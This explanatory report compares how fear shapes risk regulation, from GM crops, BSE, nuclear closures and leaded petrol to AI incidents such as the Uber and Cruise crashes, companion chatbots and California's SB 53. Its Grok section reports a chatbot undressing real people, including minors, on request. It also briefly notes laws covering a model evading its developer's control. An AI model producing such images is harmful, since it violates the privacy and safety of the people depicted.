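Europe kept GM food off most of its shelves, which gave researchers a comparison group. By 2016 people in the United States and Canada had been eating GM food for about twenty years, while western Europeans had eaten very little. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, compared trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergy in the two regions. It found no pattern that GM food could explain. The two populations differ in many other ways, so the comparison could miss a small effect, but it would probably have shown a large one.

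The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) reviewed animal feeding experiments and chemical analyses of the crops. It found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale differed from conventionally bred ones in health risk, and no conclusive evidence that GM crops had damaged the environment, though it acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) summarises 50 projects and concludes from 25 years of such work that GM organisms are no riskier in themselves than the products of conventional breeding.

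The evidence does not support the food-safety case for the European restrictions. Even if the hazard were real, they would be an odd remedy, since the EU bans the growing of most GM crops but imports large quantities of them to feed its livestock. Asking for more research on a new kind of food was reasonable in 1998, when ministers did not have the evidence available by 2016, but it was much harder to defend once the research had come in.

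### Yields, pesticides and weeds

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies of GM soya, maize and cotton. On average, farmers who planted GM crops harvested 22% more, used 37% less pesticide and earned 68% more profit. Results differed greatly between the two main types of GM crop.

| Change compared with non-GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
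|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Pesticide quantity | −42% | +2% (range −20% to +25%) |
| Pesticide cost | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +69% | +64% (too uncertain to distinguish from zero) |

The figure of a 37% cut in pesticide use comes from 121 measurements, 108 of them from insect-resistant crops. Farmers with herbicide-tolerant crops saved money mainly because they switched to a cheaper weedkiller.

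European farmers would probably also gain less than 22%. Klümper and Qaim found that yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where pests do more damage, and 12 points higher in journal articles than in other publications. For an insect-resistant crop in a rich country, their regression gives a yield gain of about 18% for estimates from journals and about 6% for estimates from other publications. They note that some of the reports outside journals came from campaign groups and fell short of scientific standards, so the true gain is probably closer to 18%. Industry funding made no significant difference to the yield results.

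Most financial estimates measure what adopters gained. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, put the total at $384.9 billion, or $106 a hectare. Brookes works for an agricultural consultancy, and the figure does not measure what Europe lost by restricting GM crops. In 2011 Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated that EU farmers were forgoing between €443 million and €929 million a year. Even the higher figure was less than 1% of the value that EU farming adds to the economy, so the restrictions cost European farmers little. They may have mattered more for the climate. Emma Kovak and colleagues calculated in 2022 that growing GM crops in the EU would cut emissions by an amount equal to 7.5% of those from EU farming, mostly because higher yields would mean less land elsewhere was converted to farming.

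The crops did cause real problems. When farmers spray the same weedkiller on the same fields every season, only the few weeds that can survive it are left to set seed. More than a dozen American weed species now tolerate glyphosate, the weedkiller that most herbicide-tolerant crops are designed to survive. Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerate older weedkillers, including dicamba, which can drift onto neighbouring fields. In 2017 dicamba damaged about 1.5 million hectares of American soya that did not tolerate it. The National Academies committee found that insects had evolved damaging levels of resistance to Bt crops where farmers ignored the recommended precautions, although Bt fields tended to have more insect diversity than fields sprayed with synthetic insecticides.

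Before letting anyone grow herbicide-tolerant crops commercially, Britain tested how growing them affected farmland wildlife. Between 2000 and 2002, researchers split about 200 fields, planting a GM crop on one half and the ordinary crop on the other. The GM halves of the beet and oilseed rape fields had fewer butterflies, fewer weeds, and fewer of the weed seeds that farmland birds eat. The GM halves of the maize fields had more weeds than the ordinary halves, probably because farmers sprayed the ordinary maize with an especially potent weedkiller that the EU later banned.

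The EU's 2001 directive addresses a real hazard by requiring companies to assess such indirect effects. But the harm comes from spraying weedkillers, and the directive regulates how crops are bred. European farmers can buy sunflowers and oilseed rape that breeders made tolerant to weedkillers by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, and those crops are exempt from the GM rules. The weedkiller glyphosate also remains legal, as the EU renewed its approval in 2023 for ten years. The 2026 law on gene-edited plants addresses the hazard more directly, because it denies its lighter rules to any plant engineered to tolerate weedkillers.

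### Golden Rice

A restriction can do far more harm when the crop is meant to prevent disease. Golden Rice carries genes from maize and a soil microbe that let it make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Severe vitamin A deficiency can blind children and leave them prone to fatal infections. Zagado, Romero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* that about two million Filipino children under five are deficient, and that a cup of cooked Golden Rice supplies 30 to 50% of a young child's average requirement.

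In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to permit commercial planting of Golden Rice. By the end of 2023 the developers had reached 1,305 households, 700 of which received five kilograms each, enough for a few days. They planned to reach 300,000 households in 2026. But in April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, according to PhilRice, the government institute that leads the project. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty", and its order also stopped an insect-resistant aubergine. In December 2025 Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* reported that the order was still in force while the Supreme Court reviewed it. In May 2026 Zagado and colleagues, who include the rice's developers, wrote that legal challenges were still delaying full commercial release.

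The court's demand for certainty is hard to reconcile with the country's other GM crops. Philippine farmers grow 741,000 hectares of GM maize, much of which makes the same kind of insecticidal protein as the aubergine. In April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, high in iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops. MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, demanded that the government suspend the rice. Its case, described in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), is partly about health and biodiversity. The group also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that farmers will fall into debt to the companies that own the seed. Feeding studies could not settle these concerns about power and money. The ownership argument applies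 poorly to Golden Rice, however, because its inventors donated the technology and farmers may save the seed.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. Their estimate assumes the rice was ready for farmers by the early 2000s. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover examined its development in the Philippines and concluded in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of local varieties. If they are right, opponents caused little of the early delay. The Philippine court order is a clearer case of opponents causing delay, because by then the rice had a permit and farmers were growing it.

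### Mad cow disease

BSE, by contrast, was a real danger to people. Its human form has killed 178 people in Britain. In 1988 the British government banned the cattle feed that spread BSE, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest organs from human food. Both rules came years before the March 1996 announcement, and cases in cattle had been falling since 1993. After the announcement, Britain also stopped the sale of meat from cattle more than 30 months old.

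A rule can address a real hazard that turns out to be smaller than people feared. In 1996 nobody could have known that the toll would be 178 deaths over three decades, even if the later rule may look excessive next to that number. Even in 2002, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that infected beef would cause between 50 and 50,000 future deaths.

The scandal also damaged trust in official assurances about GM maize, which is not known to have killed anyone. The EU's better-targeted response was to create the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, which separated the scientists who assess risks from the politicians who decide what to do about them.

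### The cost of closing reactors

The European and Philippine rules kept new products out, while Germany closed reactors that were already generating electricity, which then had to be replaced. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated how the grid would have run without the closures that followed Fukushima. It used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records, to predict how much each power plant would generate under given conditions. Comparing this estimate with the actual supply showed that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The paper put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

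Their earlier working paper gave a higher total, about $12 billion. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, $8.7 billion a year of that came from about 1,100 additional deaths caused by pollution, which values each death at roughly $8 million. The rest, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, was $1.8 billion for 36 million tons of carbon dioxide, at $50 a ton, and $1.6 billion in higher electricity prices.

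The 1,100 deaths are an estimate, since death certificates don't attribute them to the extra pollution. The researchers calculated the number from the amount of extra pollution, the number of people living downwind, and earlier studies of how pollution affects death rates. Pollution kills mostly old people, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would give a lower cost.

As a rough calculation, suppose a severe accident costs €400 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. For the closures to pay off by saving €3 billion a year, the chance of such an accident among the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 would have to be 0.75% a year, or one about every 130 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents that spread large amounts of radioactivity. At that rate, ten reactors would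 have one about every 700 years, for an expected cost of about €0.6 billion a year. Better German engineering would lower that cost, while a much costlier accident in a crowded country would raise it.

In Japan the shutdown did harm in a different way. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that imported fossil fuel had raised electricity prices, by as much as 38% in some regions, and that people used less electricity as a result. They compared deaths at different temperatures in 21 large cities and found that more people died in very cold weather after prices rose, presumably because people heated their homes less. Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. The cities held only 28% of the population, so the national figure was probably higher. For comparison, they cited earlier estimates of about 130 eventual deaths from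 Fukushima's radiation and more than 1,200 from the evacuation.

A low radiation toll doesn't prove that Japan's shutdown was pointless. The reactors had not met the earthquake and tsunami standards that Japan wrote after the accident, so checking them addressed a real hazard. But in both Japan and Germany, the rule addressed one hazard and increased another that people feared less, so a restriction can address a real hazard and still cause more deaths overall. Some Germans also objected to leaving radioactive waste to their descendants, and the cost estimates do not include what they would have paid to avoid that.

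### Driving instead of flying

Dread can cause deaths even when it leads to no regulation. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. To estimate how many died on the roads instead, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in each of the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same month in the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated that about 350 extra people had died, more than the number aboard the four hijacked planes. He later extended the count to a full year, during which fatal crashes were above the baseline every month, and put the number of extra deaths at about 1,500.

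Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon controlled for weather, road conditions and longer trends, and still found a large increase in road deaths, possibly as many as 2,300. It is less clear whether people who would otherwise have flown caused it. Americans flew roughly 20 billion fewer domestic passenger miles in the last quarter of 2001 than a year earlier. If travellers had driven half of those miles instead, two to a car, they would have added 5 billion miles of traffic. At the rural motorway rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, about 60 people would have died. Even if everyone had driven the whole distance alone, the toll would have been about 240, still short of the estimated 350.

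Some people must therefore have taken more dangerous roads, or other things contributed. Jenny Su and colleagues found that road deaths and citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs rose most in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and suggested that stress was the cause. Gigerenzer and a colleague answered in 2012 that deaths had risen most in the states where people drove more. The evidence supports a rise in road deaths after the attacks. Some of it probably came from people avoiding planes, but 1,500 is best treated as an upper estimate of those deaths.

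Security rules had a similar side effect. Blalock and colleagues estimated that baggage screening introduced at the end of 2002 cut passenger numbers by about 6%, and that the extra driving caused more than 100 deaths in three months.

### What officials owe a frightened public

Sunstein attributes such mistakes to *probability neglect*, the tendency of people feeling a strong emotion to focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He relies on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. When the chance of the outcome rose from 1% to 99%, the typical amount they would pay to avoid the loss rose from $1 to $18, but the amount for the shock rose only from $7 to $10. If voters react to the risk of a nuclear accident as the students did to the shock, they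 will demand almost as much protection when an accident is unlikely as when it is likely. Sunstein therefore wants experts to weigh costs and benefits first.

Slovic objects that experts have no neutral way to count deaths. His example is coal mining, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose 100 miners die in a year when 100,000 miners dig 100 million tons of coal. Twenty years later 60 die, but machines have cut the workforce to 40,000 and raised output to 150 million tons. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 1.0 to 0.4, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 1.0 to 1.5. Mining has become safer by the first measure and more dangerous by the second, and the choice between them depends on what one values rather than on science.

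Kahan and colleagues objected that overruling people's fears can mean overruling their values. The objection extends to beliefs about facts, since someone who distrusts big business tends to see industrial dangers as larger. Sunstein replied in 2006 that a government should respect citizens' values but need not defer to their factual mistakes, and that many fears are simply mistakes. The disagreement is about how much of a given fear would remain if people accepted the experts' facts.

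Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans about GM food in a study published in 2016. Of their respondents, 64% opposed it, and 71% of those opponents, or 45% of the whole sample, agreed that governments should prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. These absolute opponents were more disgusted than others at the thought of eating GM food, and disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers accounted for how people weighed risk against benefit. If these findings are right, better evidence would change few absolute opponents' minds.

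It is easy to agree with a strongly worded statement in a survey, however, and people who say that no benefit would change their minds may be less firm when a child's sight is at stake. Edward Royzman and colleagues also argued that the link with disgust disappears when researchers measure disgust as physical revulsion. Whatever the emotion was, it did not produce a ban in the United States, which grew more GM crops than any other country while nearly half of Americans said they wanted them prohibited.

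Claire Marris and colleagues held 55 focus groups in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain to find out what opponents of GM crops objected to, and reported the results in 2001. They also interviewed officials and company staff, many of whom believed that people opposed the crops because they were ignorant of the science and wanted zero risk. The focus group participants did know little about genetics, but they took for granted that life involves risk. They asked who needed the crops, who would profit, why nobody had consulted them and who would be responsible for unforeseen harm. When they brought up BSE, it was usually as an example of how officials behave under uncertainty, and few thought it showed that GM food was dangerous. Officials who responded with more facts about genes did not address these concerns, which made the distrust worse.

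Focus groups can show how people reason but not how many reason that way, so these results are compatible with Scott's survey. Together they suggest that much of Europe's opposition reflects concerns other than physical harm. Sunstein's argument applies to opposition based on a factual claim, such as the belief that GM food causes illness, but it has much less force against people who want a say in how others grow their food.

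Such concerns do not justify every rule. A label lets people refuse GM food at their own expense. A ban on planting also binds farmers who want the crop, and in the Philippines it most harms children, who had no part in the argument. The EU's 2015 opt-out at least allows candour, since a government can cite farm policy or town planning as its reason. The Philippine court cited scientific uncertainty, which a developer can never wholly remove.

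### Lead in petrol

People can also fear a hazard too little. In the early 1920s, General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers making the compound at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died, some raving, and dozens more fell ill. Newspapers called the compound "loony gas". New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925.

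The restrictions did not last. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined 252 drivers and garage workers and in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for further studies as use grew. Sales resumed, and for about forty years the industry paid for most of the research on the safety of leaded petrol. The 1924 deaths had involved workers handling the concentrated compound, so officials could treat them as a factory problem. Motorists got smoother engines, and no organised group was pressing for restrictions.

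The harm to everyone else was slow. Lead from exhausts settled in soil and dust, where children swallowed it, and it lowered their intelligence without making most of them visibly ill. Slovic's 1987 map of hazard ratings put lead from cars on the low-dread side. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans then alive by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.5 each.

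Smog did more than fear of lead to start the phase-out of leaded petrol in the United States. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut exhaust pollution, which they did with catalytic converters. Lead destroys these converters, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. It also ordered reductions in lead to protect health, but industry lawsuits delayed them until 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, in step with the amount in petrol. In 1985 the EPA calculated that removing most of the remaining lead would bring benefits worth more than ten times the cost. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

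## AI incidents since 2018 and the rules that followed

Leaded petrol harmed children for half a century, partly because nobody could trace a particular child's injury to it. Some AI incidents, by contrast, have had victims whom reporters could name, and in a few cases a law followed within a year or two. None of those laws has been in force for five years, so they count only provisionally as lasting restrictions.

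### How few incidents lead to rules

Editors of the AI Incident Database had recorded a public response to 48 (5%) of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. Popchanovska and colleagues report a higher rate, about 17%, partly because they count any investigation or fine.

Nobody has counted the AI incidents that led to a binding rule, but suppose, for illustration, that twenty had each led to a law or regulation somewhere in the world. That would be about one in 1,000 of the 19,565 events in the OECD's monitor, or about one in 50 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database if all twenty were in it. At either rate, a prediction that an incident would not lead to a new rule would almost always be right.

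### Six incidents side by side

The six incidents in the table are among the best known since 2018. Nobody surveyed the public beforehand about how much it dreaded each technology, so the entries for the seven conditions are judgements made in hindsight.

| | Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | Dutch childcare benefits, to 2021 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | Companion chatbots, 2023–25 | Grok images, 2026 |
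|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Car killed a pedestrian | Tax office treated parents as fraudsters | Data breach, no age checks | Car dragged an injured pedestrian | Teenagers died by suicide after heavy use | Chatbot undressed real people, including children |
| High dread | Some | Little | Little | Some | Some, among parents | Little; more anger and disgust |
| Blame clearly on the technology | Shared with safety driver | Shared with officials and a harsh law | Yes | Shared with a human driver | Disputed | Yes |
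| Trust in regulators already damaged | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the city | Partly | Partly |
| Little visible benefit | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, for children | Yes, for this function |
| Drafted rule ready | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organised advocates, weak or divided industry | No | Advocates, but no industry involved | No | Advocates, but strong industry | Advocates, but strong industry | Yes |
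| Hard to undo | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Official response | Suspended Uber's tests | Compensation, fines | Temporary order, fine | Suspended Cruise's permits, fines | California's SB 243 | British offences, EU ban |
| In force, December 2026 | No | No Dutch limit; EU duties due in December 2027 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fit | No lasting rule to judge | EU duties address the real harm | Order addressed a real harm, mostly not physical | Suspension addressed a real hazard | Addresses a real hazard with unproven remedies | Addresses a real harm |

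### Harm without a ready rule

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone.

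Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018, but left other companies alone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In between, the state legislature passed a law allowing driverless cars. The case involved a named victim and a serious design fault, but there was also a human to blame, and nobody had a restriction ready to propose.

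The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal did far more damage. Until 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many repay everything they had received, sometimes over a missing signature. From 2013 a self-learning program scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. Lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Families went bankrupt, and authorities took more than a thousand of their children into care, although researchers disagree about how many of those removals the debts caused.

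The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state began paying victims at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million and later €3.7 million. In 2022 the government opened a public register of its algorithms, but agencies had no legal duty to use it. The scandal did not produce a Dutch law limiting such software. One reason is that the program only chose whom to check, while officials applying a harsh statute demanded all the money back, so reformers concentrated on the benefits system.

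In 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT ten days after a data breach at the service. There was no identifiable victim, but the authority could act quickly because the EU already had a privacy law. The order ended within weeks because it concerned faults that OpenAI could fix, such as the lack of age checks. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

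### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 California let Cruise and its rival Waymo, a sister company of Google, charge for rides across the city at all hours, although the city's fire chief had objected that the cars got in the way of emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet.

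On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the company had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, suspended Cruise's permit the same day.

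A law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. Staff had meant to show officials the full video without describing the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. The federal car-safety regulator fined it another $1.5 million.

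Cruise's conduct probably mattered more than the crash. The DMV waited 22 days and suspended the permits only after it had seen the whole video. It left Waymo's permits in place, although they were of the same kinds and covered the same city. But the dragging also involved a software fault, which Cruise fixed by recalling all 950 of its cars, and the DMV gave safety as a separate ground for the suspension. Even if Cruise had been open from the start, it would probably have faced some limit, such as a shorter suspension.

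The suspension did not lead to a general rule. A California bill to give cities more power over robotaxis failed in 2024. Another bill passed, and since July 2026 police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. That closes a gap in enforcement but doesn't restrict the technology. Cruise went back to testing with safety drivers in 2024, and that December GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them.

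Waymo expanded to Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and by early 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025. In China, Baidu was already running hundreds of driverless taxis in Wuhan.

Researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers because a federal order has required companies to report crashes since 2021. In a paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analyzed crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

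Those figures cover too few miles to show whether robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. American traffic kills about 1.26 people per 100 million vehicle miles, so 127 million miles of ordinary driving would mean about 1.6 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a one in five chance of no deaths over that distance. Two people had died in crashes in which other vehicles ran into a Waymo car. Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

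Even so, the injury figures suggest that California's response suited the hazard. A ban on all robotaxis after the Cruise crash would probably have led to more injuries, since people would have taken the same trips in cars with human drivers. The data cover only Waymo, so they do not show that Cruise was equally safe.

### Chatbots and teenagers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months in intense conversation with one of the characters before he took his own life. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. While the legislature was considering it, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, a Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took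 effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

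The hazard is probably real, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that chatbots made any of them worse, and Character.AI settled Garcia's suit before a court could rule on what had caused her son's death. There is little evidence that a reminder every three hours protects anyone.

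On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or similar dangers. He said the bill might effectively ban the products for minors. Both bills responded to the same deaths and passed the same legislature in the same year, so the deaths cannot explain why only one became law. The industry had much more to lose from AB 1064 and lobbied hard against it.

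### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in ordinary photographs on request. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among those depicted. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, an estimate that a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, extrapolated from a sample of images that appeared to show children. X limited the function in January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that month but lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

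Britain had already passed an act in 2025 that made it a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, but ministers had not brought that section into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the Grok controversy prompted them to do so. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*.

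Ministers also had a bill they could add to. In December 2025, before the scandal, the government had said it would outlaw "nudification" tools, which turn images of clothed people into nude ones. When the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised in January to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, the bill was already in committee in the House of Lords, according to CARE (2026), a British Christian charity. Elon Musk, who owns X, accused the government of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

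The bill became law on 29 April. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that the new law makes it a crime for a person or company to make or supply programs for creating such images. Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. Ministers can also extend online safety duties to AI chatbots, some of which were not previously covered because they neither connected users to one another nor searched the web.

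In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but its proposal did not ban nudification. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the Parliament each added a version of the ban in March 2026. The amended law was ready by July, and the ban took effect on 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal broke.

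The ban covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, and all child sexual abuse material. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it to companies that offer an AI system in two situations:

1. The company intends the system to produce such material.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this, such as filtering requests and checking outputs.

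A user breaks the law only by using an AI system to make such material. The ban does not cover cartoonish images, medical uses or pictures of people who gave explicit consent. The second situation is the one that matters for Grok, because Grok is a general chatbot rather than a purpose-built undressing tool.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. The tenth, a site under Estonian law, seemed to have gone, and one day is too short to judge a ban. Researchers working for Green members of the Parliament found that the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

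Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban. The EU's Digital Services Act already obliged X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Governments passed new rules faster than they applied the old ones to X, the company that had caused the scandal. As of 3 December 2026 the Commission had not decided its case against X. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January and in October moved to deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

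The new rules address a real and severe harm, and they target the tools directly. Most of the harm is humiliation and violation of privacy, with no physical injury. Dread in the psychologists' sense played little part in the rules' adoption, since hardly anyone thought Grok's pictures were a step towards catastrophe.

### Laws that no disaster produced

The EU AI Act was not a response to an accident. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, three months after the Dutch government fell, but had already set out its plans in a 2020 white paper. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, which include software that decides who gets public benefits.

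A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and made them liable if they failed to take reasonable care and mass harm followed. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The law covers risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

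New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require independent audits of these developers every year, the first state law to do so.

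These three state laws respond to what psychologists would call dread, here the fear of disasters that could kill many people and escape control. No disaster or victim prompted them. They restrict very little. Under SB 53, a company can build and sell any model as long as it publishes its framework, follows it and reports what goes wrong. The bill that would have imposed stronger duties failed.

### The postponement of the AI Act

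The regulation that banned nudification tools also postponed the AI Act's main duties. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or public benefits, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members of the European Parliament who steered the changes, said in the Parliament's press release *AI Act* that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

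The official reason was that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, which European Parliament Research confirms. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems. Companies would have had little guidance on how to meet their duties.

Lobbying also played a part. While the Commission was reportedly considering a pause, Zenner and Hallensleben described an industry backlash and direct requests from the US government in *Don't abandon our values*. They argued that a few more months might be necessary but a long suspension would be a mistake. Hallensleben chairs the European group that writes the late standards, so he was not a neutral observer. The pressure and the missing standards both favored a delay, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

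Opinions differ on how much the EU gave up. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies to treat the package as a modest delay. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Lawmakers also softened the duty to train staff in AI and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some products out of the high-risk class. But they kept the requirement, which the Commission had wanted to drop, that companies register systems they judge not to be high-risk.

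The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start soon after it confirmed the standards were ready, and on those same dates at the latest. Lawmakers kept only the dates, so the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready. Another postponement would need another law, and if the standards remain late, pressure to postpone again will return in 2027.

The postponement suggests that AI rules are easiest to weaken before they apply. No company had yet paid to comply in full with the high-risk duties, and no citizen had yet used them. The duties also depended on standards, assessors and national offices that did not exist. A ban on one kind of product can take effect without these, although someone must still enforce it. The European rules that would best protect people like the families in the Dutch scandal will not apply until almost seven years after the Dutch government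 resigned.

### Children, ready drafts and dread

Of the six incidents, only those involving companion chatbots and Grok led to binding laws that are still in force. Both had child victims, and in both cases a draft or dormant law was already available. The Dutch scandal harmed children, but there was no draft law. In the Italian and Cruise cases, officials quickly used existing rules, but these were powers over particular companies, and the limits ended when those companies complied or gave up. The Uber case had neither child victims nor a draft law.

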